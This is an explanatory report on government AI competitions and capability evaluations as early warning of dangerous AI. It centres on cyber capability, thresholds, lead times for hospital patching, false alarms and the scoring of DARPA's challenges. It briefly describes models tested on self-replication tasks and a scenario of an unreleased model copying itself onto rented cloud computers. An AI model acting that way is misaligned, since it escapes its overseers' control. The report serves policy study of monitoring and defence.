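# Government AI competitions and capability testing as an early warning of dangerous AI

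## What was proposed, and what problem was it meant to solve?

An early warning of dangerous AI is information about a harmful ability, received early enough for someone to act before the harm occurs. Governments seek such warnings in two main ways. They pay for competitions in which teams enter AI systems to attempt the same tasks under public rules, and they run institutes that test AI models for abilities such as breaking into computers or helping to make biological weapons. Most of the contests and the clearest numbers concern computer security, so that is the best area in which to judge the idea.

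An early statement of the proposal came at a hearing in the US House of Representatives on 18 April 2018. The Subcommittee on Information Technology, chaired by the Republican Will Hurd, had called four witnesses for the last of its three hearings on AI. One was Jack Clark, then strategy and communications director of OpenAI, a non-profit research company at the time. Clark had recently co-written a report on malicious uses of AI. Representative Gerald Connolly quoted its forecast that AI would make cyberattacks more effective and harder to attribute, and asked how worried people should be.

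According to the official transcript, the House Subcommittee on Information Technology's *Game Changers* (2018), Clark answered that AI would also make defences substantially better. He said it was not yet clear whether the technology favoured the defender or the attacker, which was why competitions and government measurement "will give us a kind of early warning system". If an AI capability was about to cause something really bad, he wanted an agency to tell people, so that they could make the right regulations "before harm occurs".

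FedScoop's *Experts advise lawmakers on how to overcome AI's ethical challenges*, a press report of the hearing, has almost the same words but leaves out the clause in which Clark credited the doubt about attackers and defenders to another witness, Ben Buchanan of Harvard's Belfer Center. Buchanan had said it was uncertain whether automation would give hackers or network defenders a decisive advantage in the long run. This is much harder to measure than whether a particular tool helps attackers this year, and neither man explained how a contest would settle it.

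Clark also did not explain what a government should do after receiving a warning. A few minutes after he answered Connolly, Representative Darrell Issa asked him about export controls. Clark replied that AI runs on consumer hardware and uses high school mathematics, so governments could not regulate much of its basic development. They would have to rely on shared norms and on tracking what the technology could do. He had partly changed his mind by June 2025, when, as a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, he told Congress that the United States should control the spread of powerful AI by restricting exports of advanced chips to China, as IT Brew reported in *Anthropic co-founder makes case for proliferation of AI systems* (2025). At the same hearing, he asked for investment in security testing capacity.

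### Some terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. In March 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, showed an audience a vulnerability he had found with an AI model in Ghost, a web publishing program, according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*. An *exploit* is a working way to abuse such a flaw, and Carlini also used the model to develop one for the flaw in Ghost. A *patch* is a change to the code that removes the flaw. Under a programme that Anthropic (2026) announced in October, the company looks for vulnerabilities in free, shared software and proposes patches.

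The *offence-defence balance* describes whether a technology makes attacking or defending easier and cheaper overall. A program that finds flaws favours attackers if they can build exploits before the software's owners install patches, and defenders if the owners patch first. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the standard argument that attackers start ahead, because an attacker needs only one working exploit while a defender has to guard every way in. Carlini told his audience that the balance of the past two decades was probably ending.

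A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do or what its owner allows. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave two commercial models tasks that a program would need to master to copy itself to new machines. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the models did well at obtaining computing power but performed less consistently on the other tasks.

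Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model*, which are the numbers that determine its output. Once they are released, nobody can recall them. In September 2022, Jack Clark told a Senate committee that the best open language model was GLM-130B, from a group linked to Tsinghua University (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2022). Advanced open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so a dangerous capability that testers find in a closed model may soon appear in one that anyone can download.

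### What Clark put in writing

Clark also gave the subcommittee a prepared text, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), which has a different emphasis. In it, he asked for shared ethical norms for AI research, more support for training AI specialists, and measurement. On measurement, he drew on his work for the AI Index, a project linked to Stanford University that tracks progress in the field, and listed gaps in the available information and testing. Makers of self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret. Robotics had no standard environments for testing. There was little information about where governments and companies had deployed AI, and little coordinated assessment of whether it was ready for uses such as healthcare.

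Clark argued that the government should hold more competitions, and he named two as models. One was the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in automated cyber attack and defence that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had run. The other was xView, a set of satellite images that DIUx, another Pentagon unit, had just released for an image recognition contest. He also argued that Congress should fund long-term measurement and might make one agency "the pre-eminent measurer of AI". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, seemed to him a logical choice. Finally, he wondered whether it might be worth reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written more than 700 reports on technology for the government between 1972 and 1995.

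Clark wanted competitions "to galvanize activity in the academic and private sectors", and none of these recommendations presents them as a way to detect danger. He expected contests in robot manufacturing, drone navigation and the safety of AI systems to "catalyze progress" and lead to commercial products. At the hearing, he argued for both early warning and faster innovation. His opening statement called for a "measurement moonshot" that would show where new threats and opportunities were coming from, and he later told Hurd that every agency could create competitions "to spur innovation". These two aims can conflict, because a prize that speeds up the development of a tool also makes it possible for someone to misuse it sooner.

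Clark did see one difficulty with contests. Hurd asked how he would grade fifty teams that had all worked on, say, overpayments in Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Clark answered that organisers will get whatever goal they choose, so a badly chosen one sets everyone working mindlessly towards the wrong thing. He suggested scoring how long a person takes to get through the system, but advised the subcommittee to measure and analyse that before adopting it. This caution applies even more to a contest meant to reveal danger, because the organisers have to know in advance which ability to score.

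The lawmakers took up the innovation half of the proposal. Route Fifty (2018), a news site for state and local officials, reported Clark's contests as a way for government to drive AI forward. In September the subcommittee's two leaders, Hurd and Kelly (2018), published their conclusions in *Rise of the Machines*. They recommended a new Grand Challenge because such contests foster innovation, and cited DARPA's race for driverless cars. No vehicle got further than 7.5 miles in the race's first year, but eighteen months later five teams finished a 132-mile course. Hurd and Kelly did not mention contests as a source of warning. They also thought that NIST was well placed to help develop standards, and that an agreed way of measuring the safety and security of AI should come before any new regulation. Buchanan had asked whether AI helps attackers or defenders, but Hurd and Kelly cited his testimony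 when they wrote that the United States must not lose a decisive cybersecurity advantage to other countries. These are separate issues, because a country could lead in AI and still find that its own hospitals and power grids had become easier to attack.

### The plan of 2021

Three years later Clark, by then at Anthropic, worked out the measurement side with Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argues that companies were putting AI systems with real potential for harm into largely unregulated markets, and that governments learned of the consequences only afterwards. Its examples include commercial face recognition and faked video. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they mostly convened experts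 when an issue arose, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and haphazard.

They argued that the surprises were avoidable. The technologies then causing trouble had been in research and development for well over a decade, much AI research was public, and researchers already scored their systems on shared tests. The argument is persuasive but limited, because all the examples are cases where the outcome was already known. Tracing a harmful technology back through the research record is easier than picking out the next one from everything that is improving at the same time.

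Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. They illustrate this with face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project tested commercial systems and found that performance varied by gender and skin type, after which IBM updated its product. In 2019 NIST studied more than a hundred systems. Both were audits at a single point in time. Because companies keep updating their products, Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously.

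They proposed that governments watch several things:

- AI systems already in use, and the harm they do.
- Progress in research, through scores on standard tests and counts of publications.
- The maturity of abilities in fields that matter to a government, among them security. Here they mention recognising a speaker's voice, following a pedestrian from one camera to the next, and software that attacks or defends other software by itself.
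- The inputs to AI, such as computing power, data and money.

The inputs matter most for early warning. Whittlestone and Clark thought these inputs might sometimes give an earlier sign than performance scores, because the computing power used to develop a language model was closely related to its potential for benefit and harm. A government that knew who was using a lot of computing power would have some idea of who was about to have a very capable system.

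Clark's question from 2018 reappears here in a form that someone could work on. If monitoring showed that offensive security uses of AI were developing much faster than defensive ones, a government could act to improve the balance. For example, a jump in publications and abilities in AI for cyberattack might be a reason to spend more on cyberdefence. This comparison of growth rates is simpler than Buchanan's question about decisive advantage and does not answer it. It also requires someone to classify each piece of work as offence or defence, but a program that finds vulnerabilities belongs in both categories.

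Competitions have a smaller place in this plan than in the testimony. They are one of eight suggested pilot projects, and the examples given are contests to find vulnerabilities in widely used vision systems or to compare industrial robots. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors note that experts might learn similar things for much less money by reading research papers closely. They also describe an annual competition that Amazon held from 2015 to 2017 for robots that pick items off shelves and stow them. As the authors understood it, Amazon ended the competition because progress had been slower than the company hoped, which is useful information for someone worried about a sudden leap in robotics.

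Whittlestone and Clark worried most that a government might create a measurement body that had no connection to decision-makers or produced the wrong kind of information for them. They therefore advised starting with small projects, each for a named part of government with a definite need.

### Access, and three predictions

In a footnote to their 2021 paper, Whittlestone and Clark imagined officials testing AI systems already on the market, knowing no more about them than an ordinary customer could. They made a partial exception for security, where they expected governments to use classified data and perhaps exchange confidential information with industry about emerging threats. Asking for so little access probably made the plan easier to accept, but it limits the warning, because officials could test a model only once it was on sale, though possibly before misuse became widespread.

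The rest of the plan depended on companies continuing to publish, and that did not last. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a British policy paper that adopts the 2021 definitions, points to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, as an example. OpenAI withheld the model's size and the hardware and computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. The institute therefore asked for more than Whittlestone and Clark had. It wanted mandatory standard disclosures from companies, voluntary or compulsory sharing of commercially sensitive information, and notice to the government when a leading laboratory began a large training run. Clark had moved in a similar direction in his 2022 Senate testimony, in which he called for testing before and after deployment, with support from NIST.

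Whittlestone and Clark ended with three predictions of what would happen "over the coming years" if governments did not adopt the proposal. First, companies would take advantage of the lack of measurement to deploy AI that harmed other people, and governments would lack the tools to respond. Second, the information gap would widen until some deployment unpleasantly surprised policymakers, who would then make hurried, imprecise and uninformed law. Third, somebody else would fill the gap in measurement, most likely private companies funding schemes that served narrow commercial interests.

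These are hard to score because they have no dates or quantities and apply only if governments do nothing, whereas Britain and the United States later adopted part of the plan by setting up institutes to test models. Still, Clark evidently thought in September 2026 that an important piece was missing. "We don't have a third party that can validate what we're saying," he told an interviewer in NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). He was now speaking for one of the companies that a government would need to check.

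## How would a measurement become a warning in time to act?

If a government test shows that a new AI model can break into a hospital's network without human help, the result protects nobody unless someone acts on it. The testers need a *threshold*, a score agreed in advance that counts as alarming. When a model reaches it, they must be required to tell someone who has the power to act. The action has to take effect before attackers get an equally capable model.

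*Lead time* is the time from a warning until attackers can widely use the capability. *Response time* is the time from the warning until the defences are in place. A warning is useful only to defenders whose response time is shorter than the lead time, so the same warning can come early enough for a bank but too late for a hospital that takes longer to respond.

### From a score to someone who can act

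A warning starts with an indicator, meaning anything observable that rises with the danger. One example is the length of the hacking tasks that a model can finish by itself, measured by how long a human would take. Testers have to repeat the measurement because a single reading gives little indication of how much time is left. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

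A measurement becomes a warning when it crosses a threshold. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests as tripwires rather than forecasts, because a government can decide what to do at a given level without predicting when a model will reach it. The paper also cautions that people who disagree about where the threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block any action. AI companies publish their own thresholds, but these differ substantially, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

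Next, someone has to report the crossing. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. *23 low-regret recommendations* also proposes that CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. A government may monitor AI risk without issuing warnings. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, an index that compares countries, separately scores whether an official institution is responsible for monitoring AI risk and whether the country has issued any official AI warnings since 2024.

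A warning can also reach a government whose risk planning doesn't cover it. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, as well as those with an estimated yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000. Mengesha and colleagues think this excludes the kind of uncertain, novel risk that advanced AI poses. They suggest asking who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers today, which agency would be in charge, and whether that agency could legally order a shutdown.

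A research team tried a version of this exercise on 13 of 65 government capabilities, rating each against a range of crises. In the vast majority of cases, the team judged that a government could not use the capability in time without preparing beforehand. The ratings were somewhat better for cyberattacks and biological threats than for loss of control over an AI system, because existing agencies already handle part of the work. The team did the rating itself, with at most two ratings per capability, so the results are closer to structured opinion than to a measurement of readiness.

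A government can act on a warning and still make the wrong preparations. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government's preparations did not account for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms.

### Hospitals as a worked example

Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, AI companies can voluntarily give US agencies access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, as IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* explains. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If testers raise the alarm on the first day of access, and attackers have to wait for an open-weight model of the same ability, the lead time is roughly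 213 to 243 days, which is the 30 days of access plus the six to seven months.

Hospitals need much longer. Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, cited industry data showing that hospitals take an average of 491 days to install a patch after it becomes available, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA believes AI Cyber Challenge could upend patching* (2025). ARPA-H says that health care technology can take over a year to patch at scale, compared with days or weeks for consumer products whose vendors act quickly. On these figures, the average hospital patch arrives 248 to 278 days too late.

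Most other industries would patch in time, with four to six months to spare. They take 60 to 90 days, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of health, said in CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*.

The sum depends on several assumptions, and some of them are generous to the defenders:

- The 491 days start when a patch exists. An alarm about a model's general hacking ability comes before that, so someone still has to find the flaws and write the patches.
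- Attackers cannot steal the closed model or get around its safeguards.
- Open-weight models will take as long to catch up next time as they did last time.

Other assumptions are too pessimistic. A company might limit a model to trusted partners for months, which would add to the lead time. The 491 days are also an average, and a hospital could install a single urgent patch sooner or disconnect the vulnerable machine.

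The lag of open-weight models is the least certain number here. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders and says its setup probably underestimated the open models' abilities slightly. In a similar comparison, CAISI found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as capable in cybersecurity as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. Neither result predicts how long open models will take to match the big jump AISI saw in closed models in April.

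The measured lag also depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at developing exploits but beat them at finding known vulnerabilities, where there was therefore no lag. The exploit test seems more relevant to a hospital, since an attacker needs a working exploit to get in.

Release dates, however, may make the gap between American companies and Z.ai look smaller than it is. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies tend to hold a finished model for months before releasing it, while Z.ai probably takes days. If so, officials could gain lead time by testing models as soon as they are finished.

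The table shows how the margin changes under different assumptions. A minus sign means that the defence comes too late.

| Assumption | Lead time in days | Margin for hospitals (491 days) | Margin for most other industries (60–90 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on day 1 of a 30-day window, then Epoch AI's lag | 213–243 | −278 to −248 | +123 to +183 |
| Same lag, but testing takes all 30 days | 183–213 | −308 to −278 | +93 to +153 |
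| Alarm on day 1 of a 90-day window, then Epoch AI's lag | 273–303 | −218 to −188 | +183 to +243 |
| Testing takes all 30 days, then the low end of AISI's lag (4 months) | 122 | −369 | +32 to +62 |

The 90-day window appeared in an earlier draft of the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. It would have given hospitals two more months, which would help but is not nearly enough. Every day spent on testing also shortens the lead time. If an office tested models only every six months, a model could cross the threshold the day after a test, and the office would lose about as much time as the whole open-weight lag.

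A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working one-click exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A hospital that is slow to install patches has no lead time against such a flaw, because attackers already have access to the model when the patch comes out.

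### Why the threshold sits below the level feared

Fast progress also shrinks the margin because models keep improving while hospitals install the patch. In the 491 days, or about 16 months, that the average hospital would take, the length of the tasks that models can finish would grow fourfold at the 8-month doubling time and almost elevenfold at 4.7 months. The hospital would then face far more capable attackers than those the alarm was about.

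A government can gain time by setting the threshold lower. If an ability doubles at a steady rate, the time gained is

doubling time × log₂(level feared ÷ threshold).

A threshold at half the feared level therefore gives one doubling time of warning. Suppose the fear is a model that can complete an intrusion that would take a human expert 20 hours. To gain the eight or nine months that hospitals lack, the threshold would have to be 9 to 10 hours if the doubling time is 8 months, or 5 to 6 hours if it is 4.7 months. Faster progress requires a lower threshold, which makes it harder to persuade anyone that a model at that level justifies action.

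The threshold also has to allow for tests that understate what a model can do. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that in work by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when researchers let it process ten million tokens of text instead of two million. At the 5.7-month doubling time Lyptus found, this difference equals about ten months of progress.

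Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, put the chance of missing a crossing into a formula. They place danger on a single scale and give the tests a sensitivity, *r*, at each point on it. A model at level *y* has passed the threshold *y\**. The chance that the tests have not yet detected this is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), taken from *y\** to *y*.

The more sensitive testing there is between the threshold and the model's true level, the smaller the chance of missing the crossing. In one of the paper's illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5 and danger rises by one unit per time step. On average, a weak set of tests detects the crossing 1.5 steps late, and a set four times as sensitive detects it 0.5 steps late. Even the weak set misses the crossing altogether less than 10% of the time.

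That changes if the evaluators have not built good tests for the upper part of the scale. When sensitivity collapses above level 6, the weak tests miss the crossing about 40% of the time and the strong ones about 10%. If the threshold is above the point where sensitivity collapses, both miss it more than 80% of the time. Lowering the threshold helps because it leaves more working tests above it, and each gives evaluators another chance to notice the crossing. The numbers are only illustrative, and real dangers do not fit neatly on one scale. But the result is a good reason to set a threshold below the limit of what anyone knows how to test.

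### False alarms

Bova and colleagues assume that tests never flag a safe model. Real tests might, and if dangerous models are rare this matters a lot. Take 1,000 models, of which 1 in 20 is dangerous, and a test that catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. (These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real rates.) The test catches 45 of the 50 dangerous models. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe ones. Of 140 alarms only 45 are true, which is about 32%:

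(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

The figure is much lower than the roughly 90% most people expect because safe models outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate on safe models produces many false alarms. If half of all models were dangerous, 90% of the alarms would be correct.

Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous models but also flags more safe ones. If a lower threshold caught 49 of the 50 dangerous models but flagged a quarter of the safe ones, only about 17% of alarms would be true. Testers could instead keep the original threshold and run a second, independent test of the same quality on every flagged model. That would raise the share of true alarms to 81%, but it would miss nine or ten of the 50, compared with five for the first test alone. The second test would also use up lead time.

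How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how burdensome the response is. With 95 false alarms for every 45 true ones, acting on every alarm is worthwhile if the harm avoided in a true case is more than about 2.1 times the burden of responding to a false alarm. Telling hospitals to install security patches quickly easily meets that standard if the alternative is a wave of break-ins, but blocking the release of a valuable model might not. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for less burdensome responses, such as further testing and advice to defenders, and to require stronger evidence for more burdensome ones.

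False alarms also make the next alarm easier to dismiss. Bova and colleagues list "motivated reasoning" among the barriers to good testing, in which a company with a tight deadline dismisses an early warning as a false positive and then works to justify the dismissal. If two in three alarms are false, a company that dismisses every alarm will usually be right, which makes the habit hard to break.

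### Leading and late indicators

Some indicators change before anyone can test for the dangerous ability. Computing power is the earliest, since a developer has to assemble the chips before training a model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that most AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centres, which makes them easier to track. But better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to the estimates it cites. An alarm set at a fixed amount of computing power would therefore go off later and later relative to the danger.

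Research trends can also give early notice. Whittlestone and Clark pointed to "scaling laws", regularities in how AI systems improve with more resources, as a rough guide to systems not yet built. Such trends are harder to follow now that companies publish less.

Contest results come later than either of these, but they show what a system can actually do. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, programs built to find and repair software flaws found 18 real, previously unknown vulnerabilities. This was evidence of what such programs could do before their use became routine.

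A measurement could also go out of date quickly. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, a member of the second-placed team said that AI models were good at writing patches but much less skilled at writing exploits. He was relying on research his company had done for AISI. Fourteen months later, Epoch AI published its Firefox results, in which an open-weight model wrote working exploits.

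Incidents are late indicators. They remove most doubt about whether attackers can use an ability in practice, but usually only after someone has been harmed. American defenders decide what to patch first by using a catalogue of vulnerabilities that hackers are already exploiting. The security specialist Jen Easterly, quoted in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), wrote that defenders have less and less time to wait for such confirmation when a product is widely used and connected to the internet. An incident can still be an early warning for anyone not yet attacked. Axios reported that in August 2026 researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Other governments could treat that attack as a warning.

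The earlier an indicator is available, the weaker it is as evidence of actual danger. A sensible system would choose which models to test based on computing power, raise alarms based on test scores, and use incidents to check whether the thresholds were set correctly.

### What a score says about risk

Even a perfect score would not measure risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that established risk management starts from explicit methods for deciding how much risk is tolerable, while AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. These thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are. In the hospital example, the same model with the same score is a much greater risk to an organisation that takes 491 days to install a patch than to one that takes 60.

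Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, argues that it is hard to translate a benchmark result into a level of risk, and harder still to set clear red lines. Benchmarks often miss important abilities, and work on how AI might cause harm is at an early stage. At a minimum, he wants companies to be required to report their models' capabilities, any incidents and their stocks of hardware, with protection for employees who speak out. He wants governments to pay particular attention to AI that automates AI research, and to follow progress in other countries. He also suggests outside audits and interviews with staff, and perhaps permanent inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Officials would learn from most of these measures what a company is doing with a model, which they can't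 learn from test scores.

Proposals differ on how firmly to tie action to a threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises against treating indicators as automatic tripwires. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The paper argues that the right response depends too much on circumstances to settle beforehand, and that indicators are more useful for structuring regular assessment. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to settle who will act, and with what authority, well before a model crosses a threshold. A government could follow both recommendations by fixing in advance who must meet and how quickly, while leaving the decision open. The slowest defenders would still be exposed, since no plausible testing window gives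 hospitals 491 days.

For them the response has to start before the alarm. Barnett similarly argues that governments should act early on AI development as a whole, because they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. This argument is much easier to accept for faster patching in hospitals than for restrictions on AI itself, because faster patching would be worth having even if the feared model never arrived, while restricting AI on a false alarm could be expensive.

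## How do government competitions work, and what do their scores show?

In a government competition, a state agency sets the problems, publishes the scoring rules and pays the teams that do best. In computer security competitions, the organisers usually put flaws in the software themselves. With unmodified software, nobody would know the total number of flaws, so a team that found five might have found nearly all of them or hardly any.

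DARPA has held two contests for *cyber reasoning systems*, programs that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. The first ended in 2016 and included attacks, but only on software written for the contest. The second, which ended in 2025, used real software but awarded no points for attacks.

### Machines against machines, 2014 to 2016

The Cyber Grand Challenge was one of two contests that Clark presented to Congress as models. More than 100 teams entered, and seven of their systems competed in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, according to DARPA's *CGC*. The systems ran on a network with no outside connection and received programs that nobody had analysed before, with flaws hidden in them. The organisers based one of the challenges on SQL Slammer, a worm that spread across the internet in 2003.

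Each system had to attack its rivals' copies of the programs while repairing its own. Brumley (2018), whose company ForAllSecure built the winning system, Mayhem, explains the scoring in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*. An exploit earned points if it worked against the versions that other teams were running. DARPA's referee program also checked whether each patch kept out attackers, preserved everything the original program did and ran efficiently. If a patch slowed a program by more than 5%, Mayhem might do better to leave the flawed version running and risk an attack. DARPA then gave every team's patches to its opponents, who could copy them or look for ways around them. The contest lasted more than 95 rounds.

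Mayhem found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. It found the rest by symbolic execution, which works out mathematically which inputs lead to which parts of the code. The two methods worked best together, because symbolic execution often reached a promising part of the program, where fuzzing then found the flaw.

In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Mike Walker, who ran the contest, called it "clear proof of principle" that defence at machine speed was possible. He also expected it to speed the end of attackers' inherent advantage. The result supports the first claim much better than the second, since all the attackers in the final were machines too.

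Over the next few days, Mayhem played against human teams in the annual hacking tournament at the DEF CON security conference, which gave a more useful measurement. It came last of fifteen, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555. But the team just above it had 73,368, and Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. This showed that the best program was close to the weaker teams in an elite field, at least on this type of puzzle. DARPA ended the programme after the 2016 final, so this single result could not show a trend.

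### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

DARPA announced its second contest in 2023, and ARPA-H joined the following year. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed computing credits or advice. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, notes that the earlier contest used simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture. For the second, the organisers planted flaws in copies of open-source software that hospitals, utilities and other services rely on.

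Forty-two teams competed for places in the final. The semifinal, in August 2024, used five pieces of software, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx. DARPA gave each of the top seven teams $2 million and a year to improve its system (DARPA, 2024). In return, the teams had to agree to publish their systems after the final, which made the systems available to attackers too.

*SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed account of the final. They studied the code of all seven systems and the organisers' database, and talked to the organisers and the teams. They had a stake in the competition, since one of them, Taesoo Kim, led the winning team and several others worked for Kudu Dynamics, one of the organisers. But they also had access to records that outsiders did not.

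The final ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in credits for commercial language models. Nobody was allowed to intervene once the systems had started. The systems could use the internet only to reach those models and the material needed to build the software.

The scored part consisted of 48 challenges with 63 planted flaws, in software ranging from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. Forty flaws were in C programs and 23 in Java programs. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, inspired by old vulnerabilities, so that no language model could have seen the answers in its training data. In 16 challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole program. In the other 32, it had six hours to examine a recent change to a program, which is easier because the change shows where to look. The organisers also asked the systems to judge whether 13 bug reports,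 five of them false, were valid.

The teams received a lot of help that an attacker might not have: the source code, instructions for building it, and *harnesses*, which are small test programs that pass inputs to a particular part of the software. The organisers left five further challenges unscored because those had no harness.

### How one flaw was scored

For each challenge, a team's score was

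accuracy multiplier × (proofs + patches + report checks + linked findings).

A *proof of vulnerability*, an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave, earned 1 to 2 points. A patch earned 3 to 6, and a correct verdict on a bug report earned 0.5 to 1. A team could also link a proof, a patch and a report that concerned the same flaw. It gained up to 7 points if every link was right and lost up to 7 if any was wrong.

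The first three types of submission lost value over time, from full points at the start to half at the deadline:

points = weight × (0.5 + time left ÷ (2 × total time)),

where the weight is 2 for a proof, 6 for a patch and 1 for a report check.

Suppose a 12-hour challenge contains a flaw, and a system proves after three hours that the flaw exists. An hour later, the organisers send out a valid report of the same flaw. Six hours into the challenge, the system confirms the report, submits a patch, and links the proof, report and patch.

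| Submission | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof, with 9 of 12 hours left | 2 × (0.5 + 9/24) | 1.75 |
| Patch, with 6 of 12 hours left | 6 × (0.5 + 6/24) | 4.5 |
| Report check, with 6 of 8 hours left | 1 × (0.5 + 6/16) | 0.875 |
| Linked finding | half of (1.75 + 4.5), plus 1 for linking proof and report, plus 2 for linking patch and report | 6.125 |
| Total | | 13.25 |

The accuracy multiplier is 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were right. If the system had also made four wrong submissions in this challenge, *r* would be one half and the multiplier about 0.94, which would leave 12.4 points. Because of the fourth power, a few mistakes lower the score only slightly. A team loses almost nothing at 90% accuracy and 13% of its score at 40% accuracy.

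A bad patch could lower the score much more. The organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs of that flaw, so a patch could fail on a rival's proof. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) called this an element of game theory. If that happened here, the system would lose the 4.5 points for the patch, and the linked finding would become a penalty of about 3.9, assuming that the failed patch counts as zero in the formula. The total for the flaw would then be −1.25 points before the accuracy multiplier, so the system would have scored higher without the patch and the links.

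The organisers chose these weights to help the people who maintain software. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest, said in DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025) that plenty of people were already working on finding vulnerabilities and that patching was the gap. The weights suited a contest meant to produce repair tools, but they make the total score a poor measure of danger, because an attacker would care only about how well a system proves flaws. Team 42-b3yond-6ug's system earned the second-highest score for proving flaws but came sixth of seven overall, largely because a fault stopped it from submitting most of its patches.

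### The results and their corrections

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The table compares these results with those from the semifinal.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
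| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Many early reports give lower percentages because they use an initial count of 70 planted flaws. Carney used that count in his award ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, which made the results 77% and 61%. CyberScoop reported those percentages, and Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reported 54 of 70. The competition's administrator later reviewed the count and reduced it to 63. DARPA corrected its announcement, but its podcast still used 70 in late September.

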